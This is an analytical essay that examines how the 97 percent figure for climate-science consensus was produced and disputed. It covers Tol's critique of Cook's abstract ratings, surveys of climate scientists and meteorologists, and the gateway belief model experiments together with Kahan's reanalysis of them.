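Tol argued that correcting the volunteers' mistakes would lower the consensus to 91 percent. The first two raters had disagreed about 33 percent of the abstracts, and he used that figure to estimate how often a single rater was wrong.

His numbers fit a simple model. Suppose each rater chooses a wrong level with probability *p*, and each of the six wrong levels is equally likely. Two raters disagree if exactly one of them is wrong, or if both are wrong in different ways:

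2*p*(1 − *p*) + (5/6)*p*² = 0.33

The solution is *p* = 0.185, so 18.5 percent of individual ratings were wrong. In *p*²/6 of cases, or 0.6 percent, both raters made the same mistake and nobody noticed. The abstracts they disagreed about went on to discussion or to a third rater. Tol assumed that 18.5 percent of those decisions were wrong too, which adds errors in another 6.1 percent of all abstracts and brings the final error rate to 6.7 percent.

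Tol then had to decide which levels the wrongly rated abstracts belonged in. When the volunteers settled their disagreements, they had on average moved abstracts toward the rejection end of the scale. Tol applied this average pattern to 6.7 percent of the abstracts at every level. Cook and colleagues reconstructed the result and found that 293 abstracts moved from level 4 to rejection and 239 moved from level 4 to endorsement. With the smaller changes at other levels, endorsements rose from 3,896 to 4,025 and rejections from 78 to 379. Endorsements were then 91.4 percent of the combined total of 4,404.

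The second step is flawed because Tol's average mixed two kinds of one-level move toward rejection. A move from level 3 to level 4 leaves an abstract with no position, while a move from level 4 to level 5 turns it into a rejection. Level 4 held far more abstracts than the rejection levels, so a small error there produced hundreds of new rejections.

In practice, when the volunteers moved an abstract out of level 4, they moved it to an endorsement level 98 percent of the time and to a rejection level 2 percent. At that rate, the 530 errors Tol estimated would have produced about 10 new rejections. The volunteers also disagreed less often at level 4 than at other levels. Using the observed changes, Cook and colleagues got a consensus of 97.2 percent, slightly above the original figure.

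Settling disagreements had raised the consensus. It removed 281 endorsements and 32 rejections, but there were far fewer rejections to begin with, so they fell by a much larger share. The published reply gives the rise as less than 0.2 percentage points in its summary, but as 0.5 points in its text, from 96.6 to 97.1 percent. The counts support the larger figure.

Cook and colleagues also pointed out that Tol had not identified any of the 300 missing rejections. He could have looked for them, because the titles and ratings were public. If Tol was right, 3.7 percent of the abstracts at level 4 were really rejections, and a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 37. Cook's team had already reread a random 1,000 of these abstracts for expressions of uncertainty and found five. They are unlikely to have missed 37 rejections in that sample, even if their own views influenced their reading.

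Tol's total of 379 rejections is less absurd as a guess about whole papers. The team's own extrapolation from the author survey was that 7,603 papers took a position and 96.7 percent of them agreed with the consensus, which implies about 250 rejections but also more than 7,300 endorsements. Tol's correction left endorsements almost unchanged. Adding many rejections and hardly any endorsements will lower the consensus figure whatever the papers contain.

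Tol also argued that the ratings were unreliable because their average level, calculated in successive groups of 50, 100 and 500 ratings, drifted more than chance would allow. Cook and colleagues replied that the average level is a poor guide to the consensus. One abstract at level 1 and one at level 5 average 3, as do two abstracts at level 3, but the first pair gives 50 percent agreement and the second pair 100 percent. They repeated the test with the consensus percentage, which fell outside its 95 percent confidence interval only 1.7 to 3.2 percent of the time. The drift came almost entirely from changes in the share of abstracts with no position.

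Tol's criticism was stronger when it came to individual papers. For 63 percent of the self-rated papers, the authors chose a different level from the volunteers, and for a quarter the gap was more than one level. Cook and colleagues attribute this to the difference between an abstract and a full paper. That is plausible, but it means the ratings are a poor guide to what any particular paper says. The overall percentage holds up because only 0.7 percent of the papers switched between endorsement and rejection.

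### Which papers the searches found

In May 2013 Tol repeated Cook's search without the word "global" in "global climate change", and the number of papers rose from 13,458 to 53,359. The original search had therefore left out about three quarters of them. It had slightly under-represented meteorology, oceanography and the geosciences, and had found only 17 of the 50 most cited papers in the larger set.

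Tol thought some of these distortions lowered the measured consensus and others raised it, and concluded that the direction of the overall bias was unknown. Cook and colleagues answered that many papers on "climate change" concern a single region, and that Tol had not shown that another search would change the result. Neither side had rated the missing papers. Lynas and colleagues later searched for the broader phrase in papers from 2012 onward and found 99.5 percent agreement among abstracts that took a position. This makes it unlikely that the narrow search greatly inflated the figure, but the missing papers from the 1990s could still contain more dissent.

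A more interesting criticism, from Tol, is that papers on impacts and on mitigation should count as neutral or not count at all, because they don't examine what causes the warming. His breakdown of the ratings by subject shows what those papers contribute.

| Subject | Endorse | Reject | Endorsements as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impacts | 1,235 | 17 | 98.6% |
| Mitigation | 1,912 | 3 | 99.8% |
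| Methods | 580 | 54 | 91.5% |
| Climate of the distant past | 169 | 4 | 97.7% |

Papers on impacts and mitigation account for 81 percent of the endorsements. Without them, agreement is 749 out of 807, or 92.8 percent. Tol then assumed that the volunteers had also misread the remaining papers at the same rate, which lowered the figure to 89.9 percent. He concluded that up to 10 percent of papers "explicitly disagree" with the consensus. But 89.9 percent includes implicit ratings, and his figure for explicit ratings alone is 93.8 percent. The assumed misreading rate also depends on his premise that every impact or mitigation paper rated as taking a position should have been rated neutral, so it does not measure how carefully the volunteers read papers on methods.

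Cook and colleagues replied that rating each abstract by its wording is more precise than reclassifying whole subjects, and they are right. They also argued that people study the impacts of warming because they accept that it is happening and will continue. This argument is weaker, because someone could expect warming to continue for natural reasons.

Tol's 92.8 percent is a fair figure for the papers closer to the physical science. It shows that the 97 percent partly reflects researchers in neighbouring fields relying on the specialists, which is reasonable but adds little independent evidence about the cause of warming. The lower figure doesn't show that the specialists are divided, since most papers on methods don't test what caused the warming either. In a blog comment that Cook and colleagues quote, Tol wrote that published papers which do test this "almost unanimously find that humans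 played a dominant role".

Cook's team also reported that agreement grew between 1991 and 2011. Tol found no significant trend within either group of subjects and attributed the overall rise to the growing share of papers on impacts and mitigation. Cook and colleagues objected that the rise came in the first quarter of the period, while the mix of subjects changed only halfway through. The dispute matters little because the reported trend was only 0.10 percentage points a year, with a margin of error of 0.09.

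### The raters and their data

The 2013 paper acknowledged that the volunteers' own views could have biased them toward finding endorsements, but suggested that they might also have erred the other way by choosing "no position" out of caution. Tol also objected that the volunteers had not worked independently, citing messages from a private forum where they discussed how to rate abstracts. Cook and colleagues answered that the messages had been stolen and that the discussions were part of the volunteers' training. They also argued that an abstract, unlike a survey respondent, can't be influenced by the person reading it.

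That last argument doesn't address the worry about the volunteers who rated the papers. The author survey deals with it better. Seven authors, including Tol, publicly disputed the volunteers' ratings of their papers, but they were self-selected and few compared with the 1,200 who answered the survey. Like the survey respondents, they were judging their full papers, while the volunteers had seen only the abstracts.

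Dentelski and colleagues found some evidence that the abstracts are hard to rate. Their two raters gave the same level to only 42 percent of the 50 sceptical abstracts. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.19. Even when the raters only had to separate levels 1 to 4 from levels 5 to 7, they agreed on 62 percent, which was not significantly better than chance. These abstracts were unusually difficult, and Cook's raters initially agreed on 67 percent of an ordinary mix. But the number of rejections a study finds depends on how it rates the difficult abstracts, and as Dentelski and colleagues point out, Lynas and colleagues reported no measure of agreement between raters.

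Tol also suspected that the volunteers got tired. Twelve of them had rated an average of 1,922 abstracts each. Cook's team contacted Paul Biemer, who co-wrote the work on survey quality that Tol had cited, and he confirmed that interviewers get better with practice. It is unknown whether the same is true of unpaid volunteers who each rate a thousand or more abstracts.

To investigate, Tol had asked for the raters' identities, the time of each rating, the survey protocol and the team's notes. Cook and colleagues said they had promised the raters anonymity, that the University of Queensland's ethics rules protected it, and that they had not collected the rating times. They did release the first, second and final ratings of each abstract, and they set up a web page where anyone could rate abstracts and compare the results.

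A critic can use the released data to check the 97 percent by rereading the abstracts and counting again. The twelve busiest volunteers would each have rated about one abstract in six on average, but the data don't include even anonymous codes for the raters, so nobody outside the team can tell whether any of them leaned consistently one way. Codes might have allowed that test without revealing who the volunteers were, although some might still have been identifiable in a group of 24 people who had discussed the work online.

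## Surveys of climate scientists

In a survey, researchers can ask climate scientists directly about the cause of warming, which is often not stated in the papers used for paper counts. All respondents answer the same question, they can give graded answers, and each person counts once, however many papers they have written.

Surveys also introduce errors. Researchers have to choose whom to invite, and most of the people invited don't reply. Those who do may not read the question as intended.

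### Seventy-five out of 77 specialists

Four years before Cook's count, Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman of the University of Illinois at Chicago also reported a figure of 97 percent. They invited 10,257 Earth scientists from university geoscience departments, state geological surveys and US federal laboratories to take a survey, and 3,146 (30.7 percent) completed it. Nine in ten respondents worked at American institutions.

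Doran and Zimmerman asked whether average global temperatures had risen since before 1800, and 90 percent of respondents said yes. They then asked whether "human activity is a significant contributing factor in changing mean global temperatures", and 82 percent said yes.

The 97 percent comes from a much smaller group of 79 people who named climate science as their field and had published more than half of their recent peer-reviewed papers on climate change. Of the 77 whose answers to the second question counted, 75 (97.4 percent) said yes. The group was small because the survey invited Earth scientists of every kind, and only about 5 percent of those who replied were climate scientists. With 77 answers, the true figure could be anywhere from about 91 to 99.7 percent because of sampling error alone.

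Non-response bias threatens this figure less than one might expect from the low response rate. If specialists who doubted a human role were half as likely to reply as the rest, the two doubters who replied would represent four, and the true figure would be 75 out of 79, or 95 percent. The same bias would distort a result near the middle of the range much more, turning a true 35 percent into an observed 52 percent.

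The question's wording is a bigger weakness. "Significant" can mean large or merely detectable, so a scientist who attributed a quarter of the warming to humans could truthfully have answered yes.

### Asking how much of the warming

In March and April 2012, PBL, the Dutch government's environmental assessment agency, ran a survey with more demanding questions. *Climate Science Survey* (Strengers, Verheggen and Vringer, 2015) reports that PBL invited about 6,550 people and that 1,868 of them, about 29 percent, answered the first question. Most of the names came from papers found with the two search phrases that Cook's team used, and others came from recent climate papers and a database of climate scientists.

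The database also included about 200 people who had signed public statements against mainstream climate science. The team invited them so that the survey would cover the main criticisms. They made up almost 5 percent of respondents, and about half of them had published on climate change only outside peer-reviewed journals. Strengers and colleagues estimate that including them inflated the survey's measure of dissent by a few percentage points.

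The first question was what fraction of the warming since the mid-20th century was due to the greenhouse gases humans had added to the air. The choices ran from less than 0 to more than 100 percent. An answer above 100 percent makes sense because aerosols, tiny particles that mostly come from burning fuel, have cooled the planet, offsetting some of the warming the gases would have caused.

Verheggen, Strengers and colleagues published the main results in 2014 in *Scientists' Views about Attribution of Global Warming*. Of the 1,461 people who gave a fraction, 84 percent chose one above half. But 22 percent of all respondents answered "unknown", "I do not know" or "other". Including them lowers this share to 66 percent, the figure the blogger Tom Fuller preferred.

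Verheggen replied in *PBL survey shows strong scientific consensus* that respondents hadn't given a fraction because the question was hard, not because scientists were divided. Of the 129 people who explained why they hadn't given one, 100 mentioned the difficulty. Verheggen argued that if a survey asked for greenhouse gases' share of warming to the exact percentage point, almost everyone would decline to answer, and applying Fuller's method would give almost no consensus.

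An answer of "unknown due to lack of knowledge" can express the opinion that science can't yet settle the matter, or it can mean only that the respondent found the question hard to answer. A second question helps to separate the two. It asked respondents to rate how much greenhouse gases, the Sun, natural variability and other factors had contributed to the warming, and only 4 percent gave no definite answer. Of the rest, 86 percent rated greenhouse gases as the largest contributor or tied for largest, as did 83 percent of all respondents. Excluding those without a definite answer makes little difference here, which supports Verheggen's reading of the first question.

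Skeptical Science's *Survey confirms scientific consensus on human-caused global warming* reports that some respondents thought "warmists" had written the survey questions, but more thought the wording favoured sceptics.

### Meteorologists, and a repeat after ten years

The American Meteorological Society (AMS) surveyed its members because they were quarrelling about climate change. *Meteorologists' Views About Global Warming* (Stenhouse, Maibach and colleagues, 2014) describes the survey, which began in December 2011. The survey went to 7,062 working email addresses, and 1,854 members answered at least part of it, a response rate of 26.3 percent.

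Members who thought global warming was happening then said what had caused the warming of the past 150 years. The answers below cover everyone, including those who doubted it was happening.

| Answer | All members (1,821) | Climate scientists who publish mostly on climate (124) |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly human activity | 52% | 78% |
| Human activity and natural events about equally | 10% | 10% |
| Mostly natural events | 5% | 2% |
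| Scientists don't know enough yet to say | 20% | 6% |
| Happening, but doesn't know the cause | 1% | 2% |
| Doesn't know whether it is happening | 7% | 1% |
| Not happening | 4% | 1% |

The published figure for the specialists is 93 percent, higher than the 78 percent in the table, because it measures how many thought that humans had contributed at all. To match Doran and Zimmerman's wording more closely, the team later emailed everyone who had said that scientists didn't know enough, and asked them this question. The 5 percent of specialists who said yes were added to the 78 and 10 percent in the first two rows. On the same measure, 73 percent of all members thought that humans had contributed.

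Stenhouse has accused James Taylor of the Heartland Institute, an American think tank, of making misleading claims about the survey. Skeptical Science's *Climate Scientists and Meteorologists, Apples and Oranges* quotes Stenhouse as saying that low consensus appears only among members who aren't climate experts. He is right about whether humans contributed to warming. But in the survey paper, he and his coauthors stress that 22 percent of the most expert group didn't say humans were the main cause, and warn that treating these members as uneducated would be wrong and insulting. Leaving out specialists who gave no definite answer, as Verheggen did, would raise the share who said humans were the main cause from 78 percent to about 86.

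Asking about a 150-year period probably lowered the result. The IPCC had attributed most of the warming to humans only for the period since the mid-20th century, and six members wrote to say they would have answered differently about the last 50 years. The direction of any non-response bias is harder to guess. Stenhouse and colleagues point out that sceptical members might have ignored the survey because they felt marginalized, or answered it eagerly to be heard.

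Doran returned to the subject in *Consensus revisited* (Myers, Doran and colleagues, 2021), which surveyed Earth scientists in 2019 and found 91 to 100 percent agreement on human-caused warming, generally rising with expertise. Of the 153 respondents who were independently confirmed as climate experts, 98.7 percent said that the Earth was getting warmer mostly because of human activity. Among experts who had published at least 20 papers on climate change from 2015 to 2019, the figure was 100 percent.

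The 2019 figure is stronger evidence than Doran's first 97 percent because it comes from about twice as many specialists, and they agreed that humans were the main cause, not just a significant one. Checking expertise also matters, because people don't always describe their own accurately. Verheggen's *FAQ for the article “Scientists’ Views about Attribution of Global Warming”* reports that respondents from the sceptical lists claimed more fields of expertise than the full group, and more publications than their Google Scholar records suggested.

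### Answers on a scale

The sociologist Dennis Bray and the climate scientist Hans von Storch have surveyed climate scientists since 1996, usually asking for answers on a scale from 1 to 7. *The Bray and von Storch 5th International Survey of Climate Scientists 2015/2016* (2016) received 651 complete or partial replies to 3,879 invitations, a response rate of about 17 percent. Bray and von Storch describe their mailing list as a convenience sample, meaning that they used names they could easily get, mainly from journals, research institutes and existing lists. The respondents' answers are therefore only a rough guide to the views of the field.

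They asked how convinced scientists were that most of recent or near-future climate change is, or will be, caused by humans. The 640 answers were as follows.

| Answer | 1 (not at all) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 (very much) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 1.9% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 13.8% | 25.9% | 47.7% |

Any single percentage taken from these responses depends on which answers are counted. Counting only the top answer gives 48 percent, counting 6 and 7 gives 74 percent, and counting everything above the midpoint gives 87 percent. Fewer than 6 percent of respondents answered below the midpoint. A yes-or-no question would not have shown that about half of the scientists chose something lower than the top answer.

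Bray and von Storch also asked what share of the warming since 1850 was due to humans, and 84 percent of those who answered chose more than half. Verheggen and colleagues got the same percentage for greenhouse gases since the mid-20th century, although the two groups used different lists and asked about different periods.

The graded answers also show doubts that a question about the cause of warming would not. Fifty-five percent of respondents rated atmospheric models' handling of clouds below the midpoint, but 65 percent rated the models' ability to simulate global temperature over the next 50 years above it. Such answers can be consistent, because a model can handle clouds badly and still get the global average roughly right. A contributor to the climate blog Klimazwiebel (2014), however, called a similar contrast in an earlier survey incoherent.

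The early rounds are much less reliable. In 1996, 40 percent of respondents agreed that climate change was mostly the result of human causes. In 2003 the figure was 53 percent, and in 2008 it was 84 percent on a different question. Some of the rise may be real, but the methods changed as well. The questions didn't say which period "climate change" referred to, and RealClimate (2008) reported that someone circulated the password for one round on a mailing list of climate sceptics.

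### Classifying scientists by what they signed

In 2010, William Anderegg and colleagues studied scientists' opinions without surveying them. They listed 1,372 researchers and classified each as convinced or unconvinced by the findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The convinced group included everyone who had worked on the IPCC's 2007 report on the physical science of climate change, and the unconvinced group consisted of researchers who had signed major public statements disagreeing with the panel's findings. The team then ranked all the researchers by how many climate papers they had published. About 66 percent of the full list were convinced, compared with 97 to 98 percent of the 200 most published.

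Classifying researchers by the statements they have signed avoids non-response, but it infers their views instead of asking for them. One researcher complained that he had been misclassified because of a statement signed in 1992. In a reply on RealClimate, Anderegg, Prall and colleagues (2010) defended using old statements as comprehensive and objective. They added that he was the only one of the 50 most published researchers classed as unconvinced, so reclassifying him would strengthen their result. The method can still misclassify researchers, however, because people can change their minds without signing anything new.

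More seriously, the study omits scientists who neither worked on the IPCC report nor signed a statement. The 66 percent therefore depends on which documents the team chose and how many people signed them, and it doesn't measure the share of all scientists who were convinced. The figure for the top 200 is more informative, but the IPCC tends to pick authors who publish a lot, so part of the link between publishing and being convinced comes from how the sample was chosen. The study is good evidence that few prominent climate researchers publicly rejected the IPCC's conclusions, but it doesn't show what those who stayed silent thought.

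### Does agreement come from knowledge?

Agreement in these surveys is higher among people who specialize in climate. Two more surveys fit this pattern. In 2014, Carlton and colleagues surveyed natural scientists at large American universities, mostly in the Midwest. The Pew Research Center surveyed members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a general scientific society.

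| Survey | Statement | Everyone | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doran and Zimmerman | Humans are a significant factor | 82% | 97% of 77 |
| Carlton and colleagues | Temperatures have risen and humans are a significant factor | 92% | 97% of 306 |
| Stenhouse and colleagues | Humans have contributed | 73% | 93% of 124 |
| Stenhouse and colleagues | Mostly human | 52% | 78% of 124 |
| Pew Research Center | Mostly human | 87% | 93% of 132 |
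| Verheggen and colleagues | Greenhouse gases caused more than half | 84% | 89% of 623 |
| Verheggen and colleagues | Greenhouse gases were the largest factor, or tied | 86% | 91% of 729 |

The specialists in the last two rows are people with more than ten climate papers, and both rows leave out those who gave no definite answer.

The obvious explanation for agreement among specialists is that they know the evidence and find it convincing. But it could also reflect who becomes a specialist. People who are already worried about warming may choose to study it, while doubters may leave the field or struggle to get jobs and publish. Similarly, a survey of theologians would probably find more belief in God than a survey of all academics, but the difference could reflect who chooses to study theology rather than the strength of the evidence for God.

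The AMS survey is the best evidence that knowledge alone doesn't explain views on climate change. Stenhouse and colleagues compared how well several factors predicted members' views, holding the others constant. The strongest predictor was how many climate scientists a member thought were convinced of human-caused warming. Political ideology came next, with liberals more likely to accept human-caused warming. Expertise also predicted views, but less strongly. Stenhouse and colleagues called the idea that expertise is the single dominant influence "simplistic to the point of being incorrect".

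However, the comparison probably understates the effect of knowledge. Working in climate science teaches people what their colleagues think, so some of the effect of expertise would be attributed to perceived consensus. People who are convinced may also assume that others are too, so their own views could affect the consensus they perceive. Respondents answered only once, so the data can't show which came first.

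Stenhouse and colleagues suggest a way to distinguish the effect of knowledge from that of social influence. The evidence for a human cause of warming is much stronger for the past 50 years than for the past 150. If specialists are responding to evidence, expertise should matter more when the question covers the shorter period, while ideology should matter about as much for either period. They asked only about the past 150 years, so they couldn't test this.

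Two other results make selection an unlikely explanation for most of the agreement. Agreement among meteorologists rose from 64 percent in Doran's first survey to 91 percent in 2019, a rise that is hard to explain by who chooses to study climate. The first figure comes from only 36 people, but the true share was probably below 80 percent even allowing for sampling error. Bray and von Storch's respondents were confident that humans are causing climate change, yet they harshly criticized how models handle clouds. People who had joined the field to promote a belief would have had little reason to be so critical of its models.

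Selection and peer influence probably push the specialists' figure up somewhat. That is a reason to treat their agreement as weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgements, but not a reason to prefer the opinions of people who don't study the subject.

### Was 97 percent an outlier?

In *Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature’* (2016), Tol used the variation between groups to renew his criticism of Cook's study. He argued that its results differed from those of earlier studies, from which he cited agreement levels ranging from 7 to 100 percent. One of the low figures, 47 percent, came from the 103 economic geologists in Doran and Zimmerman's survey, who study deposits such as metal ores and fuels. The 7 percent came from the respondents to Verheggen's survey whom his team had labelled unconvinced.

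Cook replied the same year with researchers who had conducted the earlier studies. They argued that Tol had mixed experts with non-experts, and that six independent studies by members of their team had found 90 to 100 percent agreement among publishing climate scientists. They also objected that the unconvinced group scored low because its members had been selected for rejecting the mainstream view.

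Cook and colleagues are right about both low figures. A survey of people picked for their opinions can't measure how common those opinions are. Economic geologists are a legitimate group to survey, but a study of climate papers isn't an outlier just because its result differs from theirs. Skeptical Science's *Scientists Respond To Tol’s Misrepresentation Of Their Consensus Research* quotes Tol as writing that "the consensus is of course in the high nineties".

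The range of 90 to 100 percent is a little high because it combines answers to different questions. Its figure for the AMS specialists is the 93 percent who said that humans contributed to warming, while 78 percent said that humans were the main cause. Its figure for Verheggen's specialists, about 90 percent, excludes people who gave no definite answer. The reply's table also lists surveys by other researchers with results between 83 and 89 percent, although these didn't separate out the most specialized scientists.

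Verheggen's survey is the most comparable to Cook's study of abstracts, because most of the people it invited were found through the same literature search. Among all respondents with a definite view, 86 percent ranked greenhouse gases as the largest cause of warming or tied for largest, compared with the 97 percent for abstracts. Excluding the invited sceptics who had no peer-reviewed climate papers would raise the survey figure to about 88 percent. Much of the remaining gap is probably due to the survey's stricter question, since most of the abstracts counted as endorsements didn't say how much of the warming was due to humans. Scientists who publish a lot also agree more often, and a count of papers gives them more weight than a survey does.

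## The gateway belief model and its first experiments

In the survey of American meteorologists, the best predictor of members' views on global warming was how many climate scientists they thought were convinced. Ding and colleagues in 2011, and McCright and colleagues in 2013, found a similar pattern in the general public, where Americans who perceived more agreement among scientists were more likely to support climate policy.

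As with the meteorologists, however, a correlation can't show which opinion came first. An experiment gives better evidence, because researchers can change what some people think about scientists' agreement and see what else changes. In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015) used such an experiment to test what they called the gateway belief model.

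### The chain

The model has three steps:

1. A consensus message, such as "97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening", raises perceived consensus.
2. Higher perceived consensus strengthens people's belief that climate change is happening, their belief that humans are causing it, and their worry about it. The two beliefs also add to the worry.
3. Stronger beliefs and greater worry raise support for action.

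Perceived consensus is the gateway in the model because the message affects everything else only by changing perceived consensus. In the 2015 version, perceived consensus then affects support only through the two beliefs and worry.

Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2019), in *The Gateway Belief Model*, quote Luntz's memo as an early, intuitive version of the idea. They argue that people who are unsure about a question fall back on rules of thumb, such as trusting experts and assuming that a claim most experts accept is correct. They also compare consensus messages to campaigns that tell people how common a behaviour is. Many people overestimate how common binge drinking is, for example, and correcting such mistakes often changes behaviour. On this view, people's idea of what scientists think is easier to change than convictions tied to ideology.

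The model also predicts that effects shrink along the chain, because the message is about what scientists have concluded and only indirectly about how worried people should be or what anyone should do.

### The 2015 experiment

The researchers recruited 1,104 Americans from an online panel, using quotas to make the sample resemble the population, and randomly assigned them to 11 groups. Ten groups, with 989 people in total, saw the 97 percent message in different formats, including plain text, a pie chart and metaphors. The other 115 people, the control group, read entertainment news, including an article about a forthcoming Star Wars cartoon series.

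Everyone answered the same climate questions before and after, on scales from 0 to 100. The first time, these were mixed with questions on unrelated topics. The published averages were as follows.

| Answer | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | 67.0 | 79.7 | +12.7 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 73.1 | 77.0 | +3.9 |
| Belief that humans are causing it | 64.0 | 68.0 | +4.0 |
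| Worry | 62.8 | 67.3 | +4.5 |
| Support for action | 75.2 | 76.9 | +1.7 |

Perceived consensus rose far more than anything else. Part of that rise may only be people remembering what they had just read, since nearly a third of those who saw a message gave exactly 97 percent as their estimate. In an experiment on genetically modified food, Dixon found that an unrelated high number did not raise people's estimates of agreement. This makes it unlikely that just any large number would have had the same effect, but people who repeated the 97 percent may still not have believed it.

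### Multiplying the links

Mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect passes through each chain of intermediate variables. Van der Linden and colleagues fitted a model with a coefficient for each link. Being in a message group raised perceived consensus by 12.8 points. Each extra point of perceived consensus went with 0.15 points more belief in human causes, and each extra point of that belief went with 0.08 points more support for action. The indirect effect through this chain is the product of the three coefficients, 12.8 × 0.15 × 0.08 ≈ 0.15 points of support.

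The model contains five routes from the message to support, all of which start with perceived consensus.

| Route after perceived consensus | Calculation | Points of support |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that it is happening → support | 12.8 × 0.12 × 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Belief in human causes → support | 12.8 × 0.15 × 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Worry → support | 12.8 × 0.07 × 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Belief that it is happening → worry → support | 12.8 × 0.12 × 0.07 × 0.19 | 0.02 |
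| Belief in human causes → worry → support | 12.8 × 0.15 × 0.13 × 0.19 | 0.05 |
| All five | | 0.51 |

By the model's own estimate, then, the message raised support for action by about half a point on a 100-point scale.

Only the first number in each calculation comes from random assignment. People were randomly assigned to read a message or not, so the 12.8 points are an effect of the message. Becoming more convinced or more worried was not randomly assigned, so the other coefficients are correlations between changes, which show that people who raised one answer tended to raise others.

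Those correlations could have arisen because raising perceived consensus increased belief, as the model assumes. But readers who found the message persuasive, or who guessed what the researchers hoped to find, might have raised all their answers at once. The coefficient of 0.15 would then be positive even if perceived consensus had no influence on belief. The title of a later vaccination study describes this pattern: *Strong correlational but no causal evidence on the link between the perception of scientific consensus and support for vaccination*.

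### Kahan's reanalysis

The experiment allowed a causal test of the later steps, because the researchers could compare message readers with controls on every answer. The 2015 paper reported this comparison only for perceived consensus. Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studies how people form opinions about risk, made the other comparisons from the published data. In *The “Gateway Belief” illusion*, Kahan (2017) pointed out that the 2015 paper's averages for the other four answers combined readers and controls. People's answers can change when they face the same question twice, so estimating the message's effect requires subtracting the change among controls from the change among readers.

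After that subtraction, readers' belief that climate change was happening rose 2.5 points more than the controls', and their support for action rose 2.1 points more. Neither difference was statistically significant. If the message had no effect, chance alone would produce gaps at least that large in 17 and 11 percent of such experiments, respectively. The differences for belief in human causes and for worry were statistically significant but small. The message accounted for less than 0.7 percent of the variation in how much belief in human causes changed, and less than 0.5 percent for worry.

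Kahan's second objection was that the path model could hardly have failed. Its only arrow from the message led to perceived consensus. If the message raised perceived consensus, and people who changed one answer tended to change others, the product of the links would be positive even if people who read the message and controls ended up with identical support for action.

In their reply, *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach argued that an indirect effect can exist even when the overall difference between groups is too small to detect, which many statisticians now accept. They also explained that an earlier version of their model had included the missing arrows. They removed the arrows because the message had no significant further effect after controlling for perceived consensus.

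Neither argument provides the missing evidence. A small experiment can easily miss a real effect, but failing to detect an effect isn't evidence that the effect exists. *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?* reports a highly significant indirect effect of 0.50 points, but this effect is causal only if the correlations between the later answers are causal.

The reply made a stronger case with another comparison of the randomised groups. Of the people who saw a message, 40 percent increased their support by more than the median change, compared with 21 percent of controls. The corresponding figures were 50 and 35 percent for belief in human causes, and 49 and 32 percent for worry. These three differences are too large to put down to chance, but the difference for belief that climate change is happening, 45 against 39 percent, is not. The message therefore probably increased many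 people's support slightly, though the averages were too imprecise to show it.

The estimates were imprecise mainly because the control group had only 115 people. Kahan's estimate of a 2.1-point effect on support has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.5 to 4.7. That range includes both zero and the half-point effect that the path model predicts, so the experiment couldn't distinguish an effect that small from none.

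Kahan also calculated that the data on support were nine times more consistent with no effect than with an effect, but this figure overstates his case. In a sample of 1,104, the formula he used favours "no effect" unless the effect is at least about 2.6 times its standard error, a stricter threshold than the usual 2. The formula even favoured no effect on worry and on belief in human causes, where his own analysis had found significant differences.

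His criticism of the questions is harder to answer. The question about human causes began "Assuming climate change IS happening", so people who denied any warming could give a higher answer without changing their minds. The question about support asked whether people should be doing more or less to reduce climate change, without naming a policy or a cost. The average answer was already 75 out of 100 before anyone saw a message. As Landrum and Slater point out, this question may measure another attitude to climate change more than willingness to act.

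### The 2019 replication

Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach ran a larger replication, which allowed more precise estimates. They recruited 6,301 Americans and split them evenly between a message group and a control group. They posted the results online in March 2016, before Kahan's critique appeared, and published the study in full in 2019.

To hide the study's purpose, the researchers mixed the climate questions with others about drunk driving and the Apple Watch, and told people that a computer would pick a media statement at random from a large database. In fact, everyone in the message group saw the 97 percent statement as plain text, while the control group sorted words. After some questions about the new Star Wars film, everyone answered the climate questions again. All the scales except the one for perceived consensus now ran from 1 to 7.

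| Answer | Change, message group | Change, controls | Published *d* | Difference divided by the spread of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus (0–100) | 16.81 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Belief that it is happening (1–7) | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Belief in human causes (1–7) | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Worry (1–7) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Support for action (1–7) | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

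All five differences are statistically significant, which settles the dispute about whether the message does more than raise perceived consensus. Kahan was right that the first experiment had not shown these further effects, but the replication does. The results are also consistent with the 2015 data. The difference in support was 0.08 on a scale with a six-point range, or 1.3 percent of the range, compared with 2.1 percent in the first experiment. The difference in belief that climate change is happening was 2.2 percent, compared with 2.5 percent in the first experiment.

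These effects are very small. Each published *d* value is a difference divided by the spread of people's *changes*, which is narrower than the spread of their answers because most people give roughly the same answer twice. Dividing by the spread of answers, as in the leaflet example in the first section, cuts the effects on the four later answers roughly in half, so a *d* of 0.1 becomes about 0.05.

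Kahan knew of the replication when he published his critique, and objected that a massive sample can make a trivial effect statistically significant. That is a reason to examine the size of the effects, but not to prefer the smaller sample. Van der Linden and colleagues defend the size by pointing out that people read a single sentence, once, on a subject where opinions are notoriously hard to change. They add that a *d* of 0.15 corresponds roughly to moving public support from 50 to 54 percent, and that smaller margins had decided recent votes. By the same conversion, their published effect on support, 0.09, corresponds to a little over two percentage points. This assumes that slightly higher answers about whether "people" should do more translate into votes.

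Everyone in both experiments also gave an estimate before seeing the message. Someone who has just guessed 60 percent may pay more attention to 97 percent than someone who reads the figure in a news story. *Influences of study design on the effectiveness of consensus messaging*, which tested messages about medicinal cannabis, found signs that asking the questions beforehand changed the message's effect. Van der Linden's (2021) review, *The Gateway Belief Model (GBM)*, treats the contrast between guess and answer as part of how the message works, because the contrast motivates people to be accurate. If so, the experiments measure the effect of a guess followed by a correction, and the statistic alone might have a smaller effect.

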